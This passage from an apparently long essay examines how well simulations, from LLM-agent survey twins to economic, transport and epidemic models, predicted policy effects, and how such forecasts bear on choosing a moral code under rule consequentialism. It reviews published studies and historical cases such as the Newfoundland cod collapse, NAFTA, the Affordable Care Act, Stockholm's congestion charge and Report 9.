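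The two kinds of error were also nearly unrelated across countries. Li and Ji ranked the results once by individual error and once by error in the treatment effect, and the correlation between the two rankings was 0.10, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. For GPT-4o-mini, only Chile, China and Portugal were among the ten countries with the lowest error in both rankings. Two lists of ten drawn at random from 62 countries would typically share one or two. So how well the model matched a country's survey answers gave almost no indication of how well it would predict the effect of a message there.

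### Choosing a prompt by its realism

Before a policy exists, an author can tune a simulation only to people who haven't experienced it. Li and Ji imitated this by trying out prompts on 5,093 members of the control group, then using two of them on everyone.

The first prompt included the actual answers of six similar participants from the same country. It produced the lowest individual error in all three models, so an author who cared about realism would have chosen it. But it made the predicted treatment effects less accurate in eight of the nine combinations of model and outcome. For tree planting, Claude 3 Haiku's error rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. The predictions got worse even though the six examples came from people in the same experimental group. For treated participants, the prompt therefore contained real answers from treated people, which no author would have before a policy starts.

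The second prompt told the model to work out the person's values, then their beliefs and sense of obligation, and then their answer. This improved the predicted treatment effects in eight of the nine combinations and reduced overall error to between 5.4 and 5.8 points. Its effect on individual error was mixed, so an author who chose prompts for their realism could easily have rejected it.

Li and Ji suggest that the models infer actions from attitudes, though people who agree that the climate is changing often do nothing about it. Belief in climate change correlated only 0.11 with tree planting among real participants, compared with 0.39 among those simulated by GPT-4o-mini. Rewriting the interventions to argue the opposite lowered the predicted effects on attitudes, as it should, but changed the predicted effects on tree planting in no consistent direction.

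This can't be the whole explanation, because the second prompt gave the most accurate effects overall, although it raised the correlation between belief and action to 0.75, even further from the human figure. When Li and Ji told the model that attitudes and actions are only loosely connected, the predicted effects on action improved for some interventions and got worse for others. Nobody can yet explain well why one prompt produces better effects than another, so choosing the right one requires a trial to check it against.

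Li and Ji also found no consistent relationship between the two kinds of error in two further climate experiments, one in 12 countries and one in 27. But all three experiments concern climate change, and the researchers used small, cheap language models that are much less capable than current ones.

### Tests of a newer model

Recent tests of stronger models still mostly concern survey answers. For example, Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) describes how Pew used Claude Opus 4.6 to create digital twins of thousands of its panellists and generate the twins' answers to three of its surveys.

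The revised version of Park and colleagues' paper includes treatment effects and uses Claude Opus 5.5. Agents given only an interview matched 69.4% of people's survey answers, barely more than the 68.85% in the original version two years earlier. Also giving the agents each person's answers to other survey questions raised this to about 73%, while people matched their own earlier answers about 80% of the time.

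In the five experiments, agents with only demographic information exaggerated the effects by a median factor of 8.2. For agents with interviews and survey answers, the factor was 4.9. The effects are measured in Cohen's $d$, the difference between two groups' average answers divided by the standard deviation of the answers, so simulated people who are too alike will inflate it. On the survey questions, the demographic agents' answers had 70% of the spread of real people's answers. The same shortfall in the experiments would inflate $d$ by a factor of $1/0.7 \approx 1.4$, far too little to explain 8.2. Unless the agents were much more alike in the experiments than in the survey, they must also have overreacted to the treatments.

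One of the five experiments had almost no effect on people ($d = 0.04$). Agents given only demographic information showed a significant positive effect, agents given only survey answers showed a significant negative effect, and agents given both interviews and survey answers correctly showed no significant effect.

These results support realism a little more than Li and Ji's do, because the agents with the most accurate survey answers also exaggerated the effects least. But in five economic games played for real money, agents given people's interviews and survey answers predicted their choices no better than a forecast that gave everyone the average choice. The agents stayed too close to the choice that earns the most. Five experiments are very few, and Park and colleagues picked ones whose effects a sample of 1,000 could detect. Still, the results are enough to show that a much stronger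 model doesn't eliminate the exaggeration, and that the exaggeration isn't a constant factor of two that users could correct by halving the predicted effects.

### Whether simulated participants can replace real ones

Anthis and colleagues accept most of these faults but think they can be fixed by giving models more context about each person and training them further on social science data. Stanford (2025) reported in July that Anthis thought one more year of work could bring substantial improvements. The revised results from Park and colleagues partly support his view, since both remedies reduced most of the distortions they measured, but a predicted effect that is five times too large is still not accurate enough to set a budget.

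The position paper *LLM Social-Simulation Agents in the Wild Cannot Serve as Social Scientific Evidence* accepts that language models predict many experiments well, but argues that this does not justify using them in place of people. That would require an *identification strategy*, an argument with testable assumptions that the simulation reproduces the process behind people's behaviour and not just its results. In a randomized trial, random assignment is the identification strategy.

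Suppose simulated landlords raise rents when their tenants get vouchers. The language model may be drawing on research about vouchers or following a prompt that describes a greedy landlord, or rents may rise because tenants outbid one another for flats. All three would produce the same rents in the cases the author has checked, but only the third would correctly predict a smaller rise in a town with many empty flats.

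Whether a simulation's earlier successes will carry over to a new policy depends on which process produced them, so even a council that only wants a correct forecast has reason to care how the simulation works. The position paper allows simulations to produce forecasts, and the two sides therefore disagree less about forecasting than their titles suggest.

In *Validating language models as study participants*, Jessica Hullman raises a statistical objection to the common practice of showing that a model reproduces some human results and then trusting it on related questions. Even a model with small errors can give a misleading estimate of an effect if it is more accurate for some kinds of people or scenarios than for others. Hullman made a more basic objection in an earlier post, that researchers validating a simulation of something new need the human results the simulation was supposed to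 replace.

Her preferred alternative is to run a real experiment and let the simulation refine it. In one version, researchers test a policy on a random sample of people, simulate a twin of each, and then simulate many more people from the same population. They estimate the effect as

$$\hat\tau = \hat\tau_{\text{people}} + \lambda\,\big(\hat\tau_{\text{many}} - \hat\tau_{\text{twins}}\big),$$

where $\lambda$ controls how much weight the simulation gets. Suppose the effect is 5 among the real participants, 12 among their twins and 10 in the large simulated population. The twins responded more strongly than simulated people in general, which suggests that the sample happened to include unusually responsive people. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the estimate falls from 5 to 4. The simulated effects are more than twice the real one, but this exaggeration affects both terms in the brackets and cancels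 on average.

The method is sound, but so far the gains are modest. In the few demonstrations that Hullman cites, adding simulated participants improved precision at most as much as adding about 15% more real ones would, which would make a trial with 200 people about as precise as one with 230. Van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, work out when several such methods improve precision and how to divide a budget between real and simulated participants. All of these methods require a real trial.

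### What a matched trial leaves untested

Participants in most survey experiments read a text alone and answer questions a few minutes later. They don't compete with one another, so these experiments can't test whether a simulation models competition correctly. Even a field trial can produce misleading results when participants affect one another.

Suppose 200 households are looking for a home and only 100 homes are available. Without vouchers, half of the households find one. A lottery gives vouchers to 100 households, which outbid the others, so 80 of the households with vouchers find homes, compared with 20 of those without. The trial shows an effect of 60 percentage points, but all the extra homes the winners got are ones the other households would otherwise have found. If the council then gives vouchers to everybody, there are still only 100 homes, so the share of households that find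 one stays at 50%.

A simulation in which each household decides alone might exactly match the 60-point gain in the lottery but predict the same gain if the whole town gets vouchers. A simulation with a realistic housing market should predict a 60-point gain in the lottery and no gain if every household gets a voucher. To tell the two apart, researchers can vary the share of households that get vouchers from town to town and check which simulation predicts how the effect changes.

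PROGRESA's lottery chose whole villages, so the trial captured at least some of the effects that families in the same village had on one another. But the programme later supported about 10 million families. If enough children leave the fields for school, employers may offer more to those who remain, and some families will then take their children out of school again. A trial in 320 villages might not show this effect, and Todd and Wolpin's model leaves it out, because a child's wage in the model doesn't depend on how many other children work.

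Trials also end early. Todd and Wolpin point out that trials are expensive and that governments find it hard to withhold a benefit from the control group for long. The families in the PROGRESA data had received payments for little more than a year. Todd and Wolpin used their model to predict that if families could count on the subsidy from the day they married, children would complete about half a year more of schooling, and the average number of children per family would hardly change, from 4.24 to 4.28.

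The success with girls' attendance gives these long-run forecasts only limited support. When the model simulated families from marriage onwards without any subsidy, its attendance rates for children aged 12 to 15 were 6 to 10 percentage points too low, and it also considerably underestimated how many finished ninth grade. The trial can't show whether the long-run forecasts are right, because by 2003 the government had brought many of the control villages into the programme.

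## Forecasts of real policies compared with what happened

A real policy applies to everyone and can last for decades, so it can show effects that a short trial misses, such as a change in the wages children earn as adults. But without a control group, evaluators can check the predicted effect only by estimating what would have happened without the policy, even if the forecast was recorded beforehand.

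### Cod off Newfoundland

On 2 July 1992, Canada's fisheries minister, John Crosbie, stopped all cod fishing off the north-east coast of Newfoundland and Labrador, and 30,000 people lost their jobs that day. *Using Agent-Based Modelling to Inform Policy* (Edmonds and ní Aodha, 2019) describes how this happened. Government scientists had used mathematical models to estimate how many cod were in the sea and to predict how many could be caught. The models showed a growing stock, and investment in the fishery continued through much of the 1980s.

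In 1989 the fisheries department revised its models and found that it had estimated the stock at up to twice its real size. An error of that size can ruin a fishery. Suppose a government believes there are 1 million tonnes of cod and lets boats catch 200,000 tonnes a year, or 20%. If there are really only 500,000 tonnes, the boats take 40%, and that share rises as the stock shrinks unless the government cuts the quota.

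Inshore fishermen had disputed the figures for years. Several commissions looked into their complaints but, reassured by the department's model-based assessments, failed to recognise how badly the stock was doing. The later Harris Commission blamed a flawed statistical model, short and unreliable data series, weak peer review and overconfident scientists. Catch rates, for example, can mislead because trawlers go where the fish are and may still fill their nets when few fish remain elsewhere. According to Edmonds and ní Aodha, Finlayson argues that scientists and policymakers were so committed to the idea of a recovering stock that they read it back into the models.

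Researchers also point to environmental conditions and poor management, so the models may be only partly to blame for the collapse. But they gave officials a reason to discount people who had independent evidence and turned out to be right. The models' estimates of how many fish there were were wrong even before anyone used them to predict the effect of a quota. Edmonds and ní Aodha conclude that modellers should use agent-based models to explore how a policy might go wrong instead of predicting its results, an approach they call possibilistic modelling.

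### Trade after NAFTA

The North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) between the United States, Canada and Mexico took effect in January 1994. Economists had used equilibrium models to predict its effects. Kehoe's *An Evaluation of the Performance of Applied General Equilibrium Models* (2003) found that three of the most prominent models had drastically underestimated the impact on trade. Shikher's *Predicting the Effects of NAFTA* compares two early models, one of them in two versions, with a model he built later. The figures below are percentage changes in each country's total trade relative to its GDP.

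| | Actual change, 1989–2008 | Roland-Holst–Reinert–Shiells model | Brown–Deardorff–Stern model | Shikher's later model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian exports | 66.7 | 17.1 to 26.0 | 4.3 | 45.4 |
| Canadian imports | 58.2 | 10.5 to 12.3 | 4.2 | 37.1 |
| Mexican exports | 120.3 | 11.1 to 14.0 | 50.8 | 130.4 |
| Mexican imports | 64.2 | 12.4 to 13.9 | 34.0 | 58.3 |
| US exports | 39.2 | 6.0 to 7.8 | 2.9 | 24.0 |
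| US imports | 46.2 | 7.7 to 10.1 | 2.3 | 17.5 |

The early models look very inaccurate in the table partly because it compares their predicted effects with total changes, including those NAFTA didn't cause. Trade between the United States and Mexico was growing fast before NAFTA, and Mexico had been cutting its tariffs since the 1980s. In *The Effects of NAFTA on U.S.-Mexican Trade and GDP*, Arnold (2003) used a statistical model to separate the agreement's effects from other influences, such as the collapse of the peso and the long American boom. He estimated that about 85% of the growth in American exports to Mexico between 1993 and 2001, and 91% of the growth in imports from Mexico, would have happened without NAFTA.

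If 91% of the growth in Mexican exports in the table would also have happened without NAFTA, the agreement's effect would be a rise of about 11%, almost exactly what one version of the Roland-Holst–Reinert–Shiells model predicted. Shikher's model, which comes closest to the total growth, would have overstated the effect twelvefold. This calculation is crude because Arnold covers different years and only trade between Mexico and the United States, and his estimate also comes from a model. But it shows that the model with the worst predictions of total trade may have had the best prediction of NAFTA's effect.

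The models' predictions for individual industries are harder to defend. *Using the New Products Margin to Predict the Industry-Level Impact of Trade* (Kehoe, Rossbach and Ruhl, 2013) compared the Brown–Deardorff–Stern predictions for 23 industries with actual growth up to 2009. For Canadian exports to the United States the correlation was −0.28, so industries with higher predicted growth tended to grow less. Across all six trade flows between the three countries, each extra point of predicted growth went with only 0.17 points of actual growth. Events unrelated to NAFTA would weaken the relationship, but they would have hidden good predictions only if they had quite consistently favoured the industries with lower predicted growth.

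These models failed partly because they scaled up the trade that already existed. If Mexico bought no American glass before the agreement, the models would predict no purchases after it, however far the tariff fell. But trade grew most in products that countries had hardly traded before. The least-traded American exports to Canada, which together made up 10% of trade in 1989, grew 86% more than American GDP over the next 20 years, while other exports to Canada grew 28% less than GDP. For every pair of countries, an industry's initial share of little-traded products predicted its growth much better than the Brown–Deardorff–Stern model did.

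Kehoe, Rossbach and Ruhl already knew how trade had grown when they proposed this predictor, the share of little-traded products, so later agreements are a better test. *Quantitative Trade Models* (Kehoe, Pujolas and Rossbach, 2016) examined four agreements, including the one between China and New Zealand. The predictor had an average correlation of 0.49 with industries' actual trade growth, while a standard equilibrium model that is still widely used had an average correlation of zero. However, the model's results were not forecasts on record, because the researchers ran it themselves afterwards. They also left out the countries' other trade deals.

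Shikher attributes much of the earlier models' error to poor estimates of quotas and other non-tariff barriers. When he put those older estimates into his own model, its industry predictions became noticeably less accurate. His model used 1989 data, but he chose its structure after NAFTA began and took its trade-barrier estimates from a source published long afterward. Its good fit is therefore weaker evidence than an equally accurate forecast made in 1993 would have been.

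### Health insurance under the Affordable Care Act

The Affordable Care Act of 2010 expanded Medicaid, America's public insurance programme for people on low incomes, and subsidised private insurance on new marketplaces. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated the law's effects with a microsimulation of a representative sample of families, including their incomes, jobs, health and insurance. Unlike the simplest microsimulations, the model allowed people and employers to respond to prices, based on published research.

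CBO later checked its forecasts against the results. In 2010 it had projected that 92% of people under 65 would have health insurance in 2016, and 90% did, up from 83% in 2013. Its forecasts of federal spending on the subsidies and newly eligible Medicaid patients were less accurate.

| Forecast made in | Error for 2014 and 2015 combined | Error for 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| March 2010 | 14% too high | 43% too high |
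| May 2013 | 14% too low | 29% too high |

A forecast of total coverage can be nearly right because two errors cancel. Glied, Arora and Solis-Roman (2015), in *The CBO's Crystal Ball*, found that CBO had overestimated marketplace enrolment by 30% and underestimated Medicaid enrolment by about 14%. American Action Forum's *Comparing ACA Projections to Actual Performance* reports that marketplace enrolment was more than 11 million below the original forecast each year from 2016 onwards.

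CBO says the spending errors arose mainly because the economy and the responses of people and employers differed from what it had expected. Glied and colleagues estimate that CBO's forecast of marketplace enrolment would still have been off by up to 18% even if it had known the incomes and health care prices of 2014. A writer at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, says CBO expected too many healthy customers and underestimated the rise in premiums. These errors may be connected, since insurers raise premiums when fewer healthy people sign up, and higher premiums deter more healthy people.

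Court rulings and later changes to the law had less effect on spending, but one ruling greatly affected coverage. In 2012 the Supreme Court allowed states to refuse the Medicaid expansion, a decision that no model of household behaviour could have predicted. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a progressive think tank, calculates that after adjusting for states that refused, the share of people without insurance fell almost 90% as much as CBO had predicted.

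How bad a 43% error is depends on how well anyone else could have done. Three other organisations, including the government's health actuaries, had made forecasts of the same kind in 2010. CBO's forecast was much closer to the actual figures than theirs for 2014 and 2015, and about as far off as their average for 2016. A legislator who had to rely on a forecast was therefore right to prefer CBO's, even though it was far from accurate.

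### Stockholm's congestion charge

In 2006 Stockholm tried charging drivers to enter or leave the inner city on weekdays. A later review, *The Stockholm congestion charges*, gives the price as €2 at peak hours, €1.50 just before and after them, and €1 during the rest of the charging period. Traffic fell by about 22%, according to *The Stockholm Congestion-Charging Trial 2006*, a summary of the evaluation team's findings.

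When the city's planners designed the charge, they used a transport model to predict how far traffic would fall at the bottlenecks and in the centre, how many more people would use public transport, and whether drivers would crowd the roads around the city instead. Eliasson, Börjesson and colleagues (2013), in *Accuracy of congestion pricing forecasts*, found that all of these predictions were accurate enough for planning. In an earlier version of the paper, Eliasson, van Amelsfort and colleagues (2012) also report that the model did considerably better than experts who relied on their own judgement.

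*The role of volume-delay functions in forecasting and evaluating congestion charging schemes* (2015) found that a Stockholm model somewhat exaggerated the fall in traffic but substantially underestimated the time drivers saved. Such models usually calculate the delay on each road from the traffic on that road alone. But a queue at a bridge also delays drivers who turn off before they reach it, so removing a few cars can save more time than the formula predicts. In Parker's terms, the model was adequate for deciding where to charge drivers but less so for deciding whether the charge was worth its cost.

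Gothenburg introduced a congestion charge in 2013. West, Börjesson and Engelson found that the forecasts of traffic and travel times were close to the results at peak hours, but that off-peak traffic fell more than the model had predicted. Fairly good forecasts in a second city make it less likely that Stockholm's were accurate by luck.

Stockholm's congestion charge trial had no control group either, because it was "a political rather than scientific project". This matters less than it does for NAFTA, because the charge began on a single day and few other things reduce a city's traffic by a fifth so quickly. Researchers studying NAFTA had to separate its effects from those of 15 years of other changes.

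### What the better forecasts had in common

The forecasts for Stockholm and for the first years of the Affordable Care Act covered fairly short periods after the policies began. CBO's errors were larger for 2016 than for 2014 and 2015, and the NAFTA comparisons span about two decades. But a short horizon isn't enough to make a forecast accurate, because the cod scientists issued a new assessment every year and still greatly overestimated the stock.

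Physical and legal constraints also helped make some forecasts more accurate. Stockholm's drivers had a limited number of bridges to choose from, and the Affordable Care Act specified who could get a subsidy. But setting tariffs by treaty under NAFTA did little to improve forecasts for individual industries, and the Supreme Court changed one of the legal rules that CBO had relied on.

The accuracy of these forecasts seems to have depended most on measurement. Economists had measured how people respond to insurance prices, and transport researchers know a good deal about how drivers trade time against money. The cod models lacked a reliable count of the fish, and the trade models had almost no data on products that countries hardly traded. Kehoe, Pujolas and Rossbach report that an equilibrium model predicted the effects of a Spanish tax reform well, so equilibrium models don't always fail.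 These cases are too few to distinguish between the three explanations, but they suggest that an evaluator of the housing vouchers could usefully check which of the simulated responses have been measured, and whether they were measured at similar rents.

### Imperial College's Report 9

On 16 March 2020, Neil Ferguson and colleagues at Imperial College London published *Report 9*, which used an early version of CovidSim, the epidemic simulation with 940 inputs. The report became famous for forecasting 510,000 COVID-19 deaths in Great Britain. That figure came from a scenario it called unlikely, in which the government takes no action and people don't change their behaviour voluntarily. Each infected person at first infects 2.4 others, 81% of the population eventually catches the virus, and about 0.9% of those infected die. In a population of 65 million, that is roughly half a million deaths.

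People soon began to stay at home, and a week later the government ordered them to. The no-action scenario therefore never happened, and the 510,000 is an estimate of $Y_0$, which nobody can observe. Comparing it with the actual death toll doesn't test the estimate, though critics sometimes do this and call it a failed forecast. Some defenders of the lockdown credit the policy with the whole difference between the two figures, which assumes that the estimate was correct and that people would have taken no precautions by themselves.

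The model also simulated policies. If sick people isolated, their households quarantined and people over 70 kept their distance from others, it predicted about half as many deaths, around 250,000. Stricter scenarios added school closures and distancing for everyone, and switched these measures on and off according to the number of patients in intensive care. With all the measures, the model predicted between several thousand and a few tens of thousands of deaths over two years.

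The United Kingdom recorded more than 150,000 deaths in that time, but it didn't follow any of the scenarios. It timed its restrictions differently, faced more contagious variants of the virus, and began vaccinating people in December 2020. A fairer test is to run the model with the policies the government adopted. Ken Rice and colleagues did this for the first wave in a 2020 article in the *BMJ*. They found that CovidSim would have forecast deaths well if it had been run with each infected person initially infecting about 3.5 others. *Report 9* had considered only values from 2.0 to 2.6. Rice and colleagues chose 3.5 after seeing the data, so their result doesn't establish that the model could have predicted the first wave, but it does suggest that the range used for this input was a large part of the problem.

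### Forecasts that change the outcome

A frightening forecast may lead people to take precautions, which makes the forecast wrong. Suppose a forecaster publishes a forecast of $f$ thousand deaths, and the number of deaths that follows, also in thousands, is

$$D(f) = 100 - 0.5f.$$

If the forecaster predicts 100, people are careful and 50 die. If she predicts 50, they are less careful and 75 die. The forecast comes true only if $D(f) = f$:

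$$f = 100 - 0.5f, \qquad 1.5f = 100, \qquad f \approx 67.$$

Mathematicians call such a value a fixed point. A forecaster who knows how people will react can solve for it directly. She could also start at 100 and keep replacing the forecast with the outcome it would produce, which gives 50, 75, 62.5 and so on. Each step halves the distance to the fixed point. This second method fails if people react too strongly. With $D(f) = 100 - 2f$, the fixed point is about 33, but a forecaster who starts at 30 gets 40, then 20, then 60.

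In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani proved that a forecast can account for people's reactions to it and still be correct, under fairly mild conditions. Herbert Simon published a similar result for election forecasts that year. The main requirement is that the outcome changes continuously with the forecast and stays within fixed limits. A government that acts at a threshold can break this condition. Suppose it imposes a lockdown only when the forecast is 50 or more deaths, and that 20 people die with a lockdown and 80 without one. Any forecast of 50 or more then leads to 20 deaths, and any lower forecast leads to 80, so no forecast comes true.

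More than one forecast can also be capable of coming true if people believe it. A bank may fail because savers expect it to and withdraw their money, or survive because they expect it to and leave their money there. A forecaster they trust could determine which happens and would be right either way. A forecaster with a perfect record may therefore be influencing events as well as predicting them, and an evaluator can't tell from the record alone.

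Accuracy can conflict with the purpose of a forecast. In the first example, the accurate forecast of 67 leads to about 67,000 deaths, while an exaggerated forecast of 100 leads to 50,000. Scoring forecasters on accuracy would reward the one whose forecast leads to more deaths. But if a forecaster exaggerates often, people will presumably stop reacting, and her forecasts will no longer inform or protect them.

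Separate forecasts for each policy, like those in *Report 9*, avoid part of the problem, because the government can choose any of the policies without making a forecast false. But the public also reads the forecasts, so each one has to account for how people will react to it. Lucas's argument was about how people respond to what they expect a government to do, and here the forecast creates that expectation. How much this matters depends on the policy. Few drivers in Stockholm, for example, would have changed their route because of a traffic forecast.

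### Simulated politics scored against the record

LLM-agent simulations are too new to have a record like CBO's, so researchers mostly test them on past decisions. *GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,233 laws, bills and other policy documents, mostly about AI, with evidence of how companies and governments responded. A language model has to predict whether a measure will pass, which of 34 types of actor it will affect, and whether it will help or harm each one. The main tests use measures from 2024 onwards that human annotators have checked.

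The percentage of correct answers can overstate how well a program predicts whether bills pass. Of 558 AI-related bills in the US Congress, only 14 became law, so a program that always answers "no" is right 97% of the time. Le and colleagues therefore use balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates for measures that passed and measures that failed, which gives that program 0.50. A language model scored 0.80 when given the bill and 0.89 when also given information about earlier events. But a simple rule based only on where a measure was proposed scored 0.86, so most of the model's apparent skill may come from the fact that some governments adopt a far larger share of their proposals than others.

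Simulating the actors separately made predictions of who gains and who loses worse. One language model that considered all the actors together scored 0.77 out of 1, while separate agents for each actor scored 0.65. Three rounds of messages between the agents raised their score only to 0.70. In one experiment, the agents formed 77 coalitions, none of which crossed the divide between the United States and China. When the researchers told the agents to reach across it, 37 of 72 coalitions did, so as forecasts of diplomacy, the coalitions reflected the prompt more than the two countries' likely behavior.

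The benchmark scores only whether an actor gains or loses, so a bill that costs a company a thousand dollars counts the same as one that ruins it. The benchmark is useful for checking whether a simulation includes the right political actors, but a council can't use it to find out how much a policy will cost.

Leakage is also hard to avoid, because bills often take up to two years to fail. Le and colleagues found only three failed measures recent enough for a strict test. They have instead recorded predictions for 68 pending bills, which they can score after the current Congress ends in January 2027.

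Aaru's forecast of the 2024 American election was on record before the vote, but an election forecast does not predict the effect of an intervention. Even if Aaru had called every race correctly, that would not show whether its simulated voters respond realistically to a new tax.

### Which forecasts people remember

These cases are not a random sample. People remember the cod fishery because the forecast failed and thousands lost their livelihoods, but writers rarely cover quotas that worked. Suppose modellers make 200 forecasts, of which 160 are good and 40 are badly wrong. If commentators write about half of the failures but only one in twenty of the successes, a reader will find 20 failures and eight successes. Failures would then make up 71% of the published cases but only 20% of the forecasts.

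Selection can also work in the other direction, because agencies and researchers with embarrassing records have less reason to publish them. CBO assessed its own forecasts, and Eliasson belonged to the team that evaluated the Stockholm trial. Neither fact makes the results wrong, and CBO reported its 43% error openly.

Governments cause a third kind of selection when they use forecasts to choose policies. Suppose 20 policies would each create 5,000 jobs, but a simulation predicts 8,000 for ten of them and 2,000 for the other ten. The government adopts only the ten with the higher forecasts. Each adopted policy then creates 3,000 fewer jobs than predicted, even though the simulation's errors average zero across all 20. The ten underestimates never appear in the record because nobody tried those policies.

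To avoid the first two problems, an evaluator needs every forecast an author made before the results were known, including the dull ones. CBO's published projections come close to this. The Century Foundation's *CBO Reaffirms Forecast of a Dramatic Reduction in Health Coverage in 2026* reports that CBO expects 3.4 million more Americans to be uninsured in 2026 than in 2025, and 8.7 million more in 2028. Anyone can check those figures once the data are available. To check forecasts for the rejected policies, governments would need to try a few of those policies anyway, perhaps in pilots.

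## Simulating a moral system

Some moral theories depend on what would happen if nearly the whole world grew up with a different morality. Nobody can test this in a pilot, as a government can with a rejected policy, so a simulation looks like one of the few ways to find out.

### Judging a code by its results

Rule consequentialism depends on such forecasts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003), it selects moral rules solely by how good their consequences are, and those rules determine which kinds of acts are wrong. If the rules forbid a certain kind of lie, telling one is wrong even when it would do some good.

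The philosopher Brad Hooker developed a leading version of rule consequentialism in *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000). His ideal code is the one with the highest expected value if the overwhelming majority of people everywhere internalized it in each new generation. Smith quotes his full definition in *Measuring the Consequences of Rules*. It measures value by well-being, "with some priority for the worst-off", and subtracts the burdens of teaching the code. If several codes tie, the ideal code is the one closest to conventional morality. People who have internalized a code tend to follow it, feel guilty when they break it, resent others who break it, and believe that these reactions are justified. They can still make mistakes or give in to temptation.

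To find the expected value of a rule that everyone should give away a tenth of their income, Hooker would need to know how much good the money would do, how many people would keep the rule, and how much effort it would take to raise children who feel guilty about breaking it. He would then need the same information for a rule that requires half. A more demanding rule does more good when people follow it but is harder to teach, and parents have to teach it again to every generation. *Variable versus Fixed-Rate Rule-Utilitarianism* (Hooker and Fletcher, 2008) admits that comparing codes involves a great deal of "vagueness, imprecision and guesswork".

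A moral code could consist of a single rule, always to do whatever has the best consequences. *Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism* points out that whether this is the best code depends partly on whether people who accept the rule would consciously try to apply it. Working out consequences takes time, and people are likely to make mistakes in their own favour.

### How many people accept the code

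Hooker takes "overwhelming majority" to mean 90%. If he assumed everybody accepted the code, it would need no rules for dealing with people who ignore morality, and any usable code needs such rules. But he also wants a figure close to 100%, because moral rules are supposed to be for the whole society.

In 2006 Michael Ridge objected that a 90% acceptance rate is arbitrary, and that a code chosen for that rate may poorly suit societies with a different one. For example, preaching good rules seems overzealous if nine in ten people already accept them, but may be a duty if only six in ten do. Hooker and Fletcher reply that the ideal code would already include a general duty to do good for others, under which people should preach where it helps.

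Ridge instead proposes averaging a code's expected value over every possible level of acceptance. Hooker and Fletcher show how one extreme result can distort the average. In their simplified example with three levels of acceptance, code A is worth 100 at each level, while code B is worth −10 at two and 323 at the third. B therefore has the higher average, 101 to A's 100. They also object that comparing three codes at every whole percentage of acceptance would require more than 300 calculations.

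A computer could do those calculations easily, so a simulation would be useful if its assumptions were sound. It could also show the value of each code at every level of acceptance, including that code B does well at only one. Smith uses curves of these values to propose a third version, in which each generation teaches the code whose curve reaches the highest point. In her example, one code does better than a rival when each has universal acceptance, but the rival does better at about 75% acceptance than the first code does at any level.

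Setting acceptance of a moral code at 75% or 90% in a simulation doesn't show that any kind of teaching could achieve that level. *Rule-Consequentialism's Assumptions* describes a hypothetical code that seems ideal but that nobody would accept, so it could hardly be ideal under a theory concerned with consequences.

### Choices left to the programmer

Smith also argues that these comparisons often have no definite answer, and gives two reasons. Both are easy to overlook in a simulation because the program produces a number anyway.

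Her first example has three factories beside a river, which stays healthy if no more than one dumps waste in it. Burning the waste costs more than dumping it. A sensible code tells each owner to burn if exactly one of the other two is dumping. Otherwise the owner should dump, because the choice makes no difference to the river's health. All three owners can follow this code and still pollute the river, because each sees the other two dumping. They also follow it if two burn and one dumps, which keeps the river healthy.

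If the program starts with everyone dumping, nobody ever changes. If it starts with everyone burning and the owners move in turn, the first owner switches to dumping and the others keep burning. The result therefore depends on the starting state, which the author may have chosen without much thought, like the missing tie rule in the model of cooperation that Edmonds and Hales rebuilt.

Smith considers this problem fatal to rule consequentialism, but that seems too strong. A forecaster could give each pattern a probability and calculate an expected value. But those probabilities would have to come from evidence about how real factory owners behave, because the code doesn't supply them.

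Her second reason is that at 90% acceptance, one person in ten rejects the code, and the outcome depends on what that person does instead. Suppose one of two people accepts a code and the other rejects it. One possible code requires an act worth 100 to society, and a second requires an act worth 90 that also best serves the person's own interests. Conventional morality requires an act worth only 10. Openly breaking the code causes a loss of 30 through guilt and social disapproval, while a rejecter who happens to do what the code requires feels only guilt, a loss of 5.

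| What the rejecter does | First code | Second code |
|---|---|---|
| Serves their own interests | 100 + 90 − 30 = 160 | 90 + 90 − 5 = 175 |
| Follows conventional morality | 100 + 10 − 30 = 80 | 90 + 10 − 30 = 70 |

The second code is better if rejecters are selfish, and the first is better if they are conventional. An agent-based model has to include some rule for how rejecters behave, and Smith sees no principled way to choose one. Researchers could at least study how people who reject today's norms behave, though those people might behave differently under another code.

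### Consequences nobody can foresee

James Lenman argued in 2000 that we know almost nothing about the consequences of our actions. In his example, a bandit in ancient Germany spares a pregnant woman, and one of her distant descendants is Adolf Hitler. Any act that affects who is born also affects everything those people and their descendants do. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"*, many important acts plainly affect who is born, and a great many trivial ones lead to acts that do, so the consequences we can foresee are a tiny part of the total. Lenman concludes that consequences can't be the basis of morality, because a moral theory has to guide us.

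The usual reply is to treat the unforeseeable consequences as if they cancelled out. *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference* (2004) concedes that this principle has no independent proof, but argues that we couldn't make any rational decisions without it. *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, an online reply that shares its title with Lenman's article, argues that ordinary judgements about expected value still hold even when the invisible stakes are enormous.

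In *Clues for Consequentialists*, Burch-Brown (2014) uses statistical theory to argue that some patterns of action tend to have better consequences than others, even if single acts are unpredictable. This argument suits moral codes because millions of people follow them. Suppose each act under a code does 1 unit of foreseeable good, and also has an unforeseeable effect that averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1,000. The foreseeable good of one act is tiny compared with that uncertainty. Over $n$ independent acts, the foreseeable good is $n$, but the standard deviation of the total is only $1{,}000\sqrt{n}$. With 100 million acts, the foreseeable good is 100 million and the standard deviation is 10 million, so the code almost certainly does good overall.

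This calculation fails if the unforeseen effects tend in the same direction. A code of generosity might slightly slow or speed up economic growth wherever people follow it, and neither effect would average out. In 2016, Hilary Greaves distinguished simple cluelessness, where we have no reason to expect unforeseeable effects to favour either option, from complex cluelessness, where we have reasons on both sides and can't weigh them. On her view, simple cases are the only ones in which we can assume that the effects cancel. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that the distinction fails and that the problem is worse than Greaves thinks.

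Choosing a moral code looks like a complex case. A simulation that stops after 50 years leaves out any later effect on growth, which distorts the comparison because that effect differs between codes. A modeler can extend the run to 500 years, but nobody has data to check the additional 450 against.

### Axelrod's norms game

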